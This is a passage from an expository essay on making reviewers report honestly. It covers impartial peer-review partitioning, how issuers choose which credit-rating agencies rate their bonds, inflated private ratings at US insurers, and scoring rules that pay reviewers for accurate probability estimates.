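Replacing the mean with the median doesn't remove this motive. The median is strategy-proof for reviewers who want the combined score to be close to their own belief, but a reviewer who is also a competitor wants their own work to rank higher.

Suppose a reviewer's own paper has a final score of 6 out of 10, where a high score means few faults. The reviewer is also one of three people judging a competing paper and believes it deserves an 8. The other two reviewers give it 5 and 9. If the reviewer honestly reports 8, the median is 8 and the competitor finishes ahead. Reporting 5.9 instead lowers the median to 5.9, just below the score of the reviewer's own paper.

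Under the mean, the reviewer would have had to report less than 4 to get the same result, so the median makes the necessary lie smaller here. In other cases, the median makes the lie useless. If the other two reports are 7 and 9, the reviewer cannot bring the median below 7, but a report of 1 would bring the mean down to 5.7.

A rule that targets the motive has to prevent reviewers' reports from affecting what happens to their own work. Olckers and Walsh call a procedure impartial if participants' reports can't affect their own chances of winning.

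The simplest way to remove the incentive to mark rivals down is to stop limiting the number of winners. If a conference accepted every paper above a fixed standard, one author's success would no longer take a place from another, just as in the art game with fixed rewards. However, the conference wouldn't know in advance how many papers to expect, and the standard would have to mean the same thing in every field. When the number of places has to stay fixed, organisers need another method.

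### Partitioning, step by step

Partitioning is the best-studied impartial method. Suppose 100 authors have each submitted one paper to a conference with room for 30. Before anyone writes a review, the organiser divides the authors into two groups of 50 and reserves 15 places for each group. Authors review papers only from the other group. The organiser then ranks each group's papers separately and accepts the best 15 from each.

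Authors in the first group review the second group's papers, which compete only with each other. Only authors in the second group review the first group's papers, which compete for 15 places of their own. An unfair review can still hurt its target, but it can't help the reviewer's own paper.

Reserving places for each group can exclude some of the strongest papers, because they may not divide evenly. If 18 of the best 30 papers fall in one group, three of them lose their places to weaker papers from the other. With a random division of 100 papers, about two of the best 30 would miss out on average, even if the reviewers ranked every paper perfectly. The proportion shrinks as the conference grows. With 10,000 papers and 3,000 places, about 18 would miss out on average, or 0.6% of the best 3,000.

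### Why an impartial rule can't do everything

Choosing a single winner is harder. Suppose three colleagues each nominate one of the other two for a prize, and one of the three must win. No impartial rule can guarantee that a person nominated by both colleagues wins, though this seems a reasonable requirement.

Suppose Ann nominates Ben, Ben nominates Cara and Cara nominates Ann. Each has one nomination, and the rule has to choose somebody, say Ann. If Ann had nominated Cara instead, Cara would have had two nominations and the rule would have had to choose her. Ann's own ballot decided whether she won, so the rule is not impartial. The same argument works if the rule chooses Ben or Cara.

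Holzman and Moulin (2013), whose work Olckers and Walsh include in their survey, studied groups in which each member nominates one other person. They proved that an impartial rule that always chooses one winner can't guarantee both that a person nominated by everyone else wins and that a person nominated by nobody loses. In larger groups, a rule can meet either requirement alone.

One solution is to let the organiser withhold the prize, for example by giving it only to someone nominated by more than half of the group. At most one person can reach that number, and nobody's own ballot can help them reach it. A person nominated by everyone else wins, and a person nominated by nobody doesn't. But nobody wins if the nominations are spread too widely, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Cara.

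Another way around this problem is a lottery, in which the organiser draws one participant at random and gives the prize to that person's nominee. A candidate's chance depends only on how many others nominate them. In a group of ten, someone nominated by all nine colleagues wins 90% of the time, losing only if their own ballot is drawn. The drawback is that someone with a single nomination wins 10% of the time. Olckers and Walsh conclude that randomness and flexibility about the number of prizes both make impartial rules work better.

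### Partitioning a real conference

Conference papers often have several authors, and an author may have several papers, so the groups are harder to separate. If Ann wrote one paper with Ben, and Ben wrote another with Cara, all three authors and both papers must be in the same group. Otherwise, one of them could review papers that compete with their own. Xu, Zhao and colleagues represent these connections as a network that links each reviewer to every paper they have an interest in as an author, a former supervisor or a colleague at the same institution.

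They call a procedure strategy-proof if no reviewer can change the position of any paper to which the network links them. They add a second requirement because an organiser could meet this one by ignoring all the reviews and announcing an arbitrary ranking. If every reviewer ranks the papers they read from some set above the other papers they read, the final ranking must put a paper from that set above one outside it whenever a reviewer has compared the two.

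Their algorithm, which generalises partitioning, satisfies both requirements as long as the network of interests isn't too tightly connected. They found that the authorship data from an ICLR conference met this condition.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, that the final ranking respect every comparison of two papers on which the reviewers agree. They prove that, under mild assumptions about authorship, no strategy-proof procedure can meet it, even under a considerably weaker definition of strategy-proofness. An organiser who wants to stop reviewers from gaining by marking rivals down must therefore accept that the ranking will sometimes contradict a judgement on which they all agree.

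Partitioning also prevents some of the most suitable people from reviewing a paper. Suppose Ann is the best reviewer for Ben's paper, Ben for Cara's and Cara for Ann's. Two of the three must end up in the same group, so one paper loses its best reviewer. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, use this kind of cycle to show how bad the loss can be. They give every pairing of a reviewer and a paper a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reviewer's expertise fits, and compare the best total with and without partitioning. If each paper has k reviewers and each author reviews k papers, then in the worst case two groups can preserve no more than this share of the total:

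(k + 1) / (2k + 1)

With one review per paper, the limit is two thirds, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Cara. With three reviews per paper, it is four sevenths, or about 57%.

Real conferences lose much less. Dhull and colleagues tested several methods on the papers and authors of ICLR 2018, with three reviews per paper and at most six papers per reviewer. Dividing the authors at random, while keeping connected authors together, lost 16.8% of the total expertise score. Their own method, which tries to put the best-matched reviewers and authors in opposite groups so that those reviewers can review those authors' papers, lost 11.7%. They report that the earlier method of Xu, Zhao and colleagues lost 11.4%.

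A few prolific authors account for part of this loss, because their collaborations link many people. When Dhull and colleagues excused the 53 reviewers who had written more than three papers, about 2% of the pool, the loss fell to 8.9%, and the two groups, which had differed by 109 papers, became almost equal in size. The groups had similar proportions of accepted papers with or without these reviewers. Once the prolific reviewers were excused, the two groups' papers also received similar scores, so neither group would have faced much stronger competition.

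These percentages measure how well reviewers match papers, not how many decisions would be wrong. A reviewer whose expertise fits slightly less well may reach the same conclusion, particularly about a very good or very bad paper. A less expert reviewer might even be milder, because specialists tend to be the harshest critics.

If each author has one paper, using more groups can avoid any loss of expertise. In the best assignment, an author is linked to at most 2k others: the k people whose work they review and the k who review theirs. With 2k + 1 groups (seven if each paper gets three reviews), the organiser can always put linked authors in different groups, so every paper keeps its ideal reviewers. But each group needs its own share of the places, and strong papers are more likely to be spread unevenly when the groups are smaller and more numerous.

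### Motives that partitioning leaves in place

The envelope experiment gives a rough idea of how much impartiality might achieve. In the tournament where only the supervisor's assessment affected pay, students could not gain by marking rivals down, but they still did so about half as much as when they could gain. Partitioning might do better, since its reviewers judge people who are not competing with them for the same places. The experiment can't show whether it would, because no one in it rated work outside their own contest.

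Partitioning also doesn't remove the incentive to misreport for a reviewer who cares who else wins. An entrepreneur who wants a cousin to get a loan can still praise the cousin's business when the two are in different groups. A scientist who wants to hold back a competing laboratory for years has as much reason as before to find serious faults in its papers.

Separating reviewers into groups also doesn't stop two people from trading favours. If they review each other's papers from opposite groups, neither can improve their own position directly, but both gain if they agree to be lenient. The separation also means that reviewers gain nothing from careful work, since an accurate report does no more for their own paper than an unfair one.

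## What do credit ratings show about a combination rule everyone knows?

Companies that sell bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds, so the companies can choose their own reviewers. They also know in advance how regulators will combine the ratings. Taking the median gives a fixed panel of reviewers little reason to misreport, but a company can change which agencies are on its panel.

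Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B towards default, with plus and minus signs for the smaller steps, called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and the rest are high yield, or junk. Issuers want high ratings, so the pressure here is to understate severity.

A lot depends on whether a bond is rated investment grade. In an example from The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, a US insurer with a $100 million bond must set aside about $1.5 million of capital if the bond is rated BBB, less than half of what it would need at BB+. Many pension and mutual funds also limit how much junk-rated debt they hold.

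### The lower of two ratings, the middle of three

Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, describe the rule that most institutions used between 2000 and 2008: the lower rating counted if a bond had two, and the middle one if it had three. Versions of this rule appeared in the guidelines of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, and in Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital.

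Suppose S&P rates a bond BBB− and Moody's rates it one notch lower, at its equivalent of BB+. The issuer can stop there or pay Fitch, the third large agency, for a third rating.

| Fitch's rating | Rating that counts | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | BB+ | High yield |
| B | BB+ | High yield |
| BB+ | BB+ | High yield |
| BBB− | BBB− | Investment grade |
| A | BBB− | Investment grade |

A third rating can lift the bond into investment grade, but even a terrible one can't lower the bond's rating. This is because the lower of two ratings is also the median of those two and an imaginary third rating at the bottom of the scale. A real third rating replaces the imaginary one and can't be lower, so it can't pull the median down. The table also shows the median's usual resistance to exaggeration, since an A from Fitch helps the bond no more than a BBB− does.

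A third rating is also useful as insurance. If Moody's and S&P both rate a bond BBB− and one of them later downgrades it, the bond becomes junk. With a BBB− from Fitch as well, it stays investment grade.

An issuer's incentive to buy another rating depends on how many it already has. An issuer with one rating can only lose by adding a second, because the lower of the two will count. Some investors can't buy bonds with a single rating, though, which gives issuers a reason to get another anyway. The effect of a fourth rating depends on the exact rule. The NAIC used the second-highest rating from 2004 and switched to the second-lowest in 2007. With three ratings, both rules pick the middle one, but a fourth could only help under the first rule and can only hurt under the second. The switch therefore removed the reason to buy a fourth rating but not the reason to buy a third.

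In July 2008, US banking regulators proposed classing each bond by its lowest rating, however many ratings it had, to discourage what they called "ratings arbitrage". Under that rule, an additional rating could not have improved a bond's class, but issuers would have had a reason to buy as few ratings as possible.

### Why pay for a third opinion?

Bongaerts and colleagues tested three explanations for why issuers buy a third rating, partly using credit spreads. A credit spread is the extra yield a bond pays over a comparable government bond, so a lower spread means cheaper borrowing.

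| Explanation | Who should buy a third rating | When it should lower the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Issuers whose risk is hard to judge | Whenever it confirms the other two, anywhere on the scale |
| Rating shopping | Issuers who expect a better rating | Whenever it is better, anywhere on the scale |
| Regulatory certification | Issuers for whom it could decide the bond's class | Only when it puts the bond in investment grade |

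The sample consisted of US corporate bonds that both Moody's and S&P had rated. Almost all large bonds had both ratings, so the optional third agency was nearly always Fitch, which had rated the bond in 68% of the observations. The ratings cover 2000 to 2008. The main price data contain 44,366 observations, one per bond per quarter, from July 2002 to the end of 2008.

On the same bonds, Fitch's ratings also averaged about half a notch above Moody's and 0.4 notches above S&P's. When an issuer added a Fitch rating, the rating that counted improved about a quarter of the time.

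Bond prices responded to new Fitch ratings only at the investment-grade line. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade and Fitch rated it investment grade, its spread fell by about 30 basis points (0.30 percentage points). When Fitch rated it high yield, the spread rose by about 11 basis points, although that rise was not statistically significant on its own. The 41-basis-point difference is worth about 410,000 dollars a year to a company borrowing 100 million. Elsewhere on the scale, a new Fitch rating had no significant effect, whether it was above, equal to or below the average of the other two.

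Issuers' decisions followed the same pattern. A split across the investment-grade line roughly doubled the rate at which bonds acquired a Fitch rating, while a split across the A− line, which matters much less to regulators, had no significant effect. Companies with volatile share prices bought fewer Fitch ratings, whereas they should have bought more if issuers had wanted to reduce uncertainty.

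Fitch's ratings also added little information about default. Bongaerts and colleagues scored each agency's one-year predictions on a scale where 0% is random and 100% is perfect. Moody's scored 77.9%, S&P 76.5% and Fitch 71.8%. Adding Fitch's rating to either of the others didn't improve the prediction.

Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that issuers buy third ratings mainly for certification. They found some signs that issuers shop for better ratings, but only at the investment-grade line. When Moody's and S&P disagreed, an added Fitch rating improved the rating that counted about 65% of the time on average, and about 85% of the time when the two ratings fell on opposite sides of that line. This result comes from only 569 observations, and they call it suggestive.

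The study isn't a true experiment, because issuers chose when to approach Fitch. A company that expected good news might have requested a rating just before the news lowered its spread. But companies all along the rating scale can expect good news, and the spread fell significantly only where the rating changed the bond's class.

### Lehman's index rule

A 2005 rule change provides a cleaner test. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had classified each bond in its widely followed indices by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. From July 2005, it also counted Fitch's rating and used the middle of the three. A bond with investment-grade ratings from Fitch and one other agency could now enter the investment-grade index, even though neither the agencies' opinions nor the regulators' rules had changed.

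In *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014) found that bonds gained value when the new rule moved them up to investment grade. The ratings were already public, so new information about the borrowers is unlikely to explain the gain. The result also suggests that "regulatory" certification is too narrow a name, because investors who follow an index can create the same demand for a favourable class as regulators do.

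The price gain shows why an issuer would want a third rating, but it isn't evidence that issuers responded by buying more of them. Testing whether they did would require comparing how often issuers with split ratings approached Fitch before and after the change.

### Honest agencies, chosen by the issuer

An issuer can benefit from the rule without any agency misreporting its belief. Suppose agencies disagree about a borderline bond, and each independently has a 50% chance of rating it investment grade. With two ratings, both must be favourable, so the bond has a 25% chance of reaching investment grade. If the issuer buys a third rating whenever the first two disagree, the chance rises to 50%.

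The bond's chance of reaching investment grade rises further if the issuer can keep an unfavourable rating private and try another agency. With up to three attempts at breaking the tie, the chance is 69%. Real agencies study much the same accounts, so their opinions aren't independent and the gain would be smaller. It would be larger if the issuer knew which agency was the most lenient.

Strategy-proofness offers no protection here, because the issuer isn't a reviewer. It influences the median by deciding whose honest opinion will be included.

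### Agencies that compete for customers

Agencies may also inflate their own ratings to win business. That is a different problem, because an agency that wants to be hired again has a motive besides making the combined rating match its belief. Inflation also differs from selection, which changes which agencies rate a bond without changing any agency's standards. When ratings are inflated, the same agency rates similar borrowers more favorably than it used to.

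Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch's market share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. The rise was small. According to Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share went with a 0.19-notch increase in S&P's average rating.

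Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question with similar data. Vu and colleagues report that the effect disappeared once Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries and excluded regulated firms. If Fitch did more business in industries that would have had high ratings anyway, its market share would be correlated with its competitors' ratings even if competition had no effect.

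The re-examination weakens the evidence from US corporate bonds, but studies of other markets have found inflated ratings. Vu and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Canadian companies by Bae and others, which found that the smaller agency DBRS issued more favourable and less informative ratings as S&P's market share grew.

Their own study covers the ratings of 132 national governments from 2000 to 2016. When Fitch's regional share was one standard deviation higher, average ratings were about 1.6 notches higher at Moody's and one notch higher at S&P. The effect was stronger for governments that paid for their ratings, and an agency has more to gain by flattering a paying customer.

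More competition doesn't always inflate ratings. The three larger agencies became stricter as DBRS expanded, even though its ratings of governments averaged 0.3 notches above those of the other agencies. Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger agencies were protecting their reputations and trying to undermine a new rival's credibility.

Selection and inflation can reinforce each other. When a rule makes a favourable third opinion valuable, customers go to the agency most likely to provide one, and other agencies may lower their standards to compete.

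### Private ratings at insurance companies

Recent concern centres on private letter ratings, which agencies disclose only to the issuer and selected investors, or only to the investor who pays. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a Chicago Fed working paper, report that US life insurers' holdings of privately rated investments grew tenfold after 2017, to 478 billion dollars in 2025. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that ratings on insurers' private loans may have been systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, October 2025).

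If a bond has only one rating, there is nothing to combine, and whoever chooses the agency chooses the only rater. Nearly all of these ratings are favourable. S&P Global (2026) found that 94.7% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers bought in the third quarter of 2025 counted as investment grade. But insurers mostly want safe bonds, so this figure alone doesn't show that the ratings were too high.

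Default rates are better evidence. Drexler and Polacek examined about 86,000 bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, about 10,000 of them privately rated. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43% of the privately rated ones defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. Among junk bonds, the two rates were about the same.

Private ratings were too high by about one notch overall and about three notches for the safer bonds, according to estimates that adjust for other differences between the bonds. Only 64 of the privately rated bonds defaulted, so different outcomes for a few bonds could change these estimates noticeably.

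Investors seem to have priced in the risk that the private ratings understated. The privately rated bonds paid about 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, partly because they were harder to sell. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with similar spreads, the difference in default rates almost vanished. But capital requirements depend on the rating, not the price.

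Capital requirements also help explain who used private ratings. In 2017, the NAIC proposed new capital charges, which took effect in 2021 and affected some insurers much more than others. The insurers with the largest increases turned to private ratings most. If insurers had only wanted to keep borrowers' information confidential, the size of the increase shouldn't have mattered.

Drexler and Polacek point out that earlier studies found ratings to be stricter when investors, rather than issuers, paid for them. A strict rating helps an investor who wants to be warned about risk. But an insurer that must hold more capital when a rating is low has reason to want a high one, just as an issuer does.

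A Columbia Business School study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi reached a similar estimate in June 2026. As The Royal Gazette reports, they found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade, which puts private ratings two to three notches too high. Correcting the ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more in capital.

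Morningstar DBRS called the study's conclusions "severely flawed" and objected that the study treats all agencies alike. KBRA, another large provider of private ratings, argued in a research note reported by Private Equity Wire that the study exaggerates both the problem and its consequences for insurers' capital. Both agencies sell the ratings in question, but DBRS's objection matters because the data don't show which agency rated the assets that lost money. If insurers took most of their business to a few lenient agencies, the average would look much the same as if every agency had lowered its standards.

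An earlier NAIC review has a related weakness. It covered 109 securities that the NAIC's own staff had rated and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. But insurers have more reason to seek another rating when the staff's grade is low, so the sample may exaggerate how generous private ratings are in general, while showing quite well what an insurer can gain by changing raters. The NAIC retracted the report for further editorial work after the industry objected, and had not published a new version as of June 2026.

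According to a press report reproduced in an annex from ESMA, the European Union's financial markets regulator, private ratings from smaller agencies were about three notches higher than the NAIC's own ratings, and those from larger agencies were about two notches higher. If the smaller and larger agencies rated similar securities, choosing a small agency accounts for only about one of the three notches.

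### What regulators have changed

The NAIC's recent reforms concern which ratings count, not how they are combined. The NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) acknowledges that an agency needed only to apply and be recognized by the Securities and Exchange Commission for its ratings to count.

A May 2026 proposal would test agencies' ratings for consistency and could remove an agency whose ratings were persistently unreliable. Commenters at the August meeting objected, asking for more protection for agencies and room for different rating methods (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026, *NAIC Report*). The NAIC sent the proposal back for revision.

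Regulators can challenge individual ratings. The NAIC adopted this power in August 2024 and planned to start using it in January 2026. KBRA (2026) noted in June that the start had been delayed, but the minutes of an August meeting (NAIC, *Invested Assets (E) Task Force*, 2026) show that the process was operational.

A challenge begins when a regulator or a member of the NAIC's staff thinks a rating is unreasonable. If a staff committee agrees, it requests information from the insurers that hold the security and makes its own assessment. The case goes further only if that assessment differs from the agency's rating by at least three notches. A group of regulators then hears both sides and votes on whether to disregard the agency's rating.

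The three-notch requirement protects agencies from challenges over ordinary disagreement, but it also allows the most profitable exaggeration. An agency that believes a bond deserves BB+ needs to add only one notch to make it investment grade. Under the new process, that BBB− rating is safe from challenge unless the NAIC's staff would rate the bond BB− or lower. If private ratings are two to three notches too high on average, many inflated ratings would stand.

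After a successful challenge to an agency's rating, the insurer may still be able to use a rating from another approved agency. The NAIC staff's own rating applies only when there is no alternative, so an insurer that expects a challenge has a reason to obtain a second favourable rating in advance.

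## Can payments for accuracy make honest severity ratings worthwhile?

The fee an issuer pays a rating agency does not depend on the rating's accuracy. An organiser who can later observe how severe a problem was could instead pay reviewers more for accurate reports. Olckers and Walsh list three ways to discourage manipulation: impartial rules, audits and rewards for truthful reports. They find that researchers have studied rewards less than impartial rules.

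These payments usually require the reviewer to state the probability that a flaw will turn out to be critical, instead of rating it 8 out of 10. A scoring rule is a formula that converts the stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. It is proper if no report gives a higher expected payment than the reviewer's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. The difference matters because a flat fee of five dollars is also proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but it gives the reviewer no reason to be accurate.

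### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is

score = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the reviewer's belief is p, the expected score works out to

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

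The reviewer controls only the last term, which is zero when the report equals the reviewer's belief. Overstating or understating by d therefore costs the reviewer d² on average.

Squaring the error is essential because deducting the plain distance between r and y rewards exaggeration. Under that formula, a reviewer who believes there is a 60% chance that a flaw is critical would earn more on average by rating it as certainly critical than by reporting 60%.

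| Report | Expected score, 1 − (r − y)² | Expected score, 1 − distance between r and y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The plain distance is suitable, however, when the goal is to learn a reviewer's median. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that when the outcome is a number, a reviewer's best report is the mean of their beliefs under the squared error and the median under the plain distance. For example, a reviewer who sees a 60% chance that a flaw rates 2 and a 40% chance that it rates 9 should report 4.8 under the squared error and 2 under the plain distance. Both reports are honest, so a form that asks for "the severity" should specify whether to report the mean or the median.

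Strictly proper rules can also rank the same forecasters' accuracy differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters report 90% and 51%. The second forecaster's error is slightly smaller, and the Brier score gives that forecaster the better expected score. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, gives the better expected score to the first.

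### From one event to a severity scale

A scale of low, medium, high and critical needs more than one probability. The organiser can ask for the chances that the problem is at least medium, at least high, and critical, then apply the Brier score to each answer and add up the results. Statisticians call the total a ranked probability score. Honest answers give reviewers the best expected score on each part, and therefore the best expected total.

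If a reviewer's honest answers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 but they report 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, their expected total falls by 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.19. The score also accounts for the order of the levels. If a flaw turns out to be critical, a reviewer who was certain it was high gets one of the three answers wrong, while a reviewer who was certain it was low gets all three wrong. A score that treated the levels as unrelated categories would penalise both reviewers equally.

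The harder problem is to find an event that reveals the true severity. For a bond, default is a reasonable choice. For a software flaw, the organiser could wait to see whether attackers exploit it, but this could take years and depends on the attackers' interest as well as the flaw. Asking a specialist to try to build a working attack would be quicker. The organiser could also use the score that the vendor and the person who reported the flaw later agree on.

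Reviewers will learn to predict whatever standard the organiser chooses. If the standard is a later panel's rating and that panel inflates severity, reviewers will earn the most by inflating too. With a sound standard, payments for accuracy can also reduce miscalibration, because reviewers who want to earn more have a reason to find out where their past ratings went wrong.

Small errors cost a reviewer very little. If a perfect report earns 100 dollars, a reviewer who overstates a probability by ten percentage points loses one dollar on average.

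### Why a cut-off defeats the score

The Brier score guarantees honesty only if the score is all the reviewer cares about. Suppose a team blocks a release when a reviewer puts the chance of a critical flaw at 0.70 or higher, and the reviewer wants the release blocked. Zhou and colleagues derive a simple condition for when lying pays. If the reviewer must overstate by d to reach the cut-off, the block is worth b to them, and the organiser multiplies the score by a weight η, then exaggeration pays whenever

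b > ηd²

A reviewer whose honest rating is 0.55 has to overstate it by 0.15 to secure a block. If the accuracy payment has a weight of 1, overstating costs the reviewer 0.0225. If the block is worth 0.05 to the reviewer, they gain by lying, and the organiser would need a weight above about 2.2 to prevent it.

That weight would still not deter a reviewer who believes 0.65. This reviewer has to overstate by only 0.05, which costs 0.0025, so the weight would have to exceed 20. For a belief of 0.69, it would have to exceed 500. No finite weight is enough for every belief, because the overstatement needed can be arbitrarily small.

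| Weight on the score | Beliefs that a reviewer gains by reporting as 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Each tenfold increase in the weight narrows this range by a factor of only about three. Larger payments are still useful, because the remaining exaggerations come from reviewers who nearly agree that the team should act. If the organiser chose the cut-off well, blocking a release at 0.68 instead of 0.70 does little harm.

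The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows their report will decide the outcome. On a panel, a reviewer may see only a one-in-five chance of that. The expected benefit of exaggerating then falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and a reviewer who believes 0.55 does better by being honest, even with a weight of 1.

Accuracy payments work differently when the organiser averages the reports, because the benefit of exaggerating is then proportional to the size of the exaggeration. If raising the average by one unit is worth v to a reviewer on a panel of n, overstating by d gains the reviewer vd/n but reduces the accuracy payment by ηd², where η is the payment's weight. The reviewer does best by overstating by v/(2nη). With v = 0.5, a panel of five and a weight of 1, that is 0.05, and doubling the weight halves it. Some exaggeration always remains, but each report shifts by a small, predictable amount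 instead of jumping to a cut-off or to the end of the scale.

### Subtracting what the reviewer gains

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a more direct remedy, called compensation. In its example, a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the mayor to rent it, so an ordinary scoring rule leaves the forecaster with a reason to exaggerate that chance.

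Boutilier's payment has two parts:

payment = proper score − the expert's benefit from the decision

The expert receives the benefit from the decision itself and loses the same amount from the payment. Only the proper score remains, so honesty is best. In the example of the blocked release, the reviewer who believes 0.55 compares these totals:

| | Honest report of 0.55, no block | Report of 0.70, block |
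|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.7525 | 0.7300 |
| Benefit from the decision | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Total without compensation | 0.7525 | 0.7800 |
| Total with compensation | 0.7525 | 0.7300 |

Boutilier proves that only payment rules of this form can make honesty optimal in this setting. An organiser who ignores the expert's interest therefore can't remove the incentive to lie by switching to another scoring rule.

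The organiser doesn't have to announce the cut-off in advance. They only have to promise to deduct from the expert's payment whatever the expert gains from the decision, as long as the expert can check afterwards what the decision was. Keeping the cut-off secret without this deduction reduces the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, because an expert can still guess roughly where the cut-off is.

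The organiser must know what each decision is worth to the expert, in the same units as the payment. If the organiser knows only that the block is worth between 0.04 and 0.06 and deducts the midpoint, the error is at most 0.01. But with a weight of 1, an error of that size can make an exaggeration of up to 0.10 worthwhile. Boutilier's general bounds follow the same pattern. He notes that lies matter least near the cut-off, where the organiser is almost indifferent between the two decisions, and suggests designing the score to penalise errors most in that region.

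Zhou and colleagues, who also tried these payments on AI agents, add a charge that makes it more expensive to exaggerate past the cut-off. Suppose a platform selects two of three contributions, and the contributors honestly believe theirs have a 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 chance of being relevant. If the third contributor reports 0.75, their contribution displaces the second. The platform charges them 0.7, the value the displaced contribution would have had, and credits them with the value of their own, which they expect to be 0.6. They therefore expect to lose 0.1 by lying, in addition to receiving a lower score.

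This extra charge shrinks in proportion to the exaggeration rather than to its square. If the platform underestimates the benefit of selection by 0.01, a reviewer who faces compensation alone can still gain by exaggerating by up to 0.10. The extra charge lowers that limit to about 0.01.

Under either version, the organiser can deduct only the benefits it knows about. A platform can calculate what it pays an agent for being selected, but a conference can't easily put a price on a reviewer's satisfaction at seeing a rival fail, and the reviewer has good reason to misstate it.

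Reviewers may also refuse to take part. If a block is worth 0.9 to a reviewer, the deduction exceeds their expected score and they would owe the organiser money. A reviewer who expects to get their preferred decision anyway may do better by staying silent. Boutilier shows that guaranteeing participation in every case may require a payment as large as the biggest difference the decision could make to the reviewer. He recommends choosing experts whose interests match the organiser's or whose stake is small, or requiring employees to give forecasts as part of their job.

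### When the decision hides the outcome

The rain forecast can always be scored, because the mayor's choice of where to hold the ceremony doesn't affect whether it rains. But if a team fixes a software flaw before release, nobody learns how much damage it would have done, so the reviewer's severity rating can't be scored the same way.

Scoring only the predictions whose outcomes are observed gives reviewers a new reason to lie. Suppose a reviewer has no interest in whether the program is released, and is paid a Brier score if the team releases it but nothing if the team blocks it. If the reviewer believes 0.75 and reports it, the team blocks the program and the reviewer earns nothing. Reporting 0.69, just below the cut-off of 0.70, gives the reviewer an expected payment of about 0.81.

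If the organiser instead pays a fixed fee and deducts a penalty of (r − y)² when an outcome appears, the bias changes direction. A reviewer who believes 0.55 expects to lose about 0.25 if the team releases the program and nothing if the team blocks it. Reporting 0.70 ensures that no outcome appears, so the reviewer avoids the penalty. The way the organiser pays for untested predictions can therefore lead reviewers to either deflate or inflate their ratings.

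Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The latest forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever investment it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind and pays nothing, because the expert has not improved the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

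They credit Othman and Sandholm with first noticing this problem, and prove that a market of experts has strict incentives for honesty only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Otherwise nothing the experts say about an action that is never taken can affect their pay. When an action is taken, the organiser divides the score by the probability of taking it:

payment = score ÷ probability of the action taken

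The organiser then pays more for predictions about an unlikely action when that action is taken, so the expected payment is the same as if every prediction had been tested. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per test. If the assistant could pick any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

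The probability of taking an inferior action can be very small but not zero, so a security team would occasionally have to release a program that it believed to be dangerous. Wherever possible, the team should randomise a test instead. For example, it could have a specialist attack a random 5% of the flagged flaws in an isolated copy of the program, and then fix all of the flagged flaws. Zhou and colleagues use random checks in this way, to learn the outcome rather than to catch liars. They set the chance of a check before anyone reports, and they also check contributions that the platform didn't select.

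Payments vary widely when checks are rare. With a 5% chance of a check, a score of 0.75 pays 15 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. Reviewers who dislike risk may then adjust their ratings to reduce it. Witkowski and colleagues note that rewarding better scores with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize avoids this problem, because every reviewer prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

Several researchers have tried to avoid randomising the decision. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) relies on experts who report simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports. They can't be sure which decision will follow, and under certain conditions that uncertainty can replace a random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes three mechanisms that preserve the incentive to report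 honestly under a fixed decision rule.

### Paying for good advice instead

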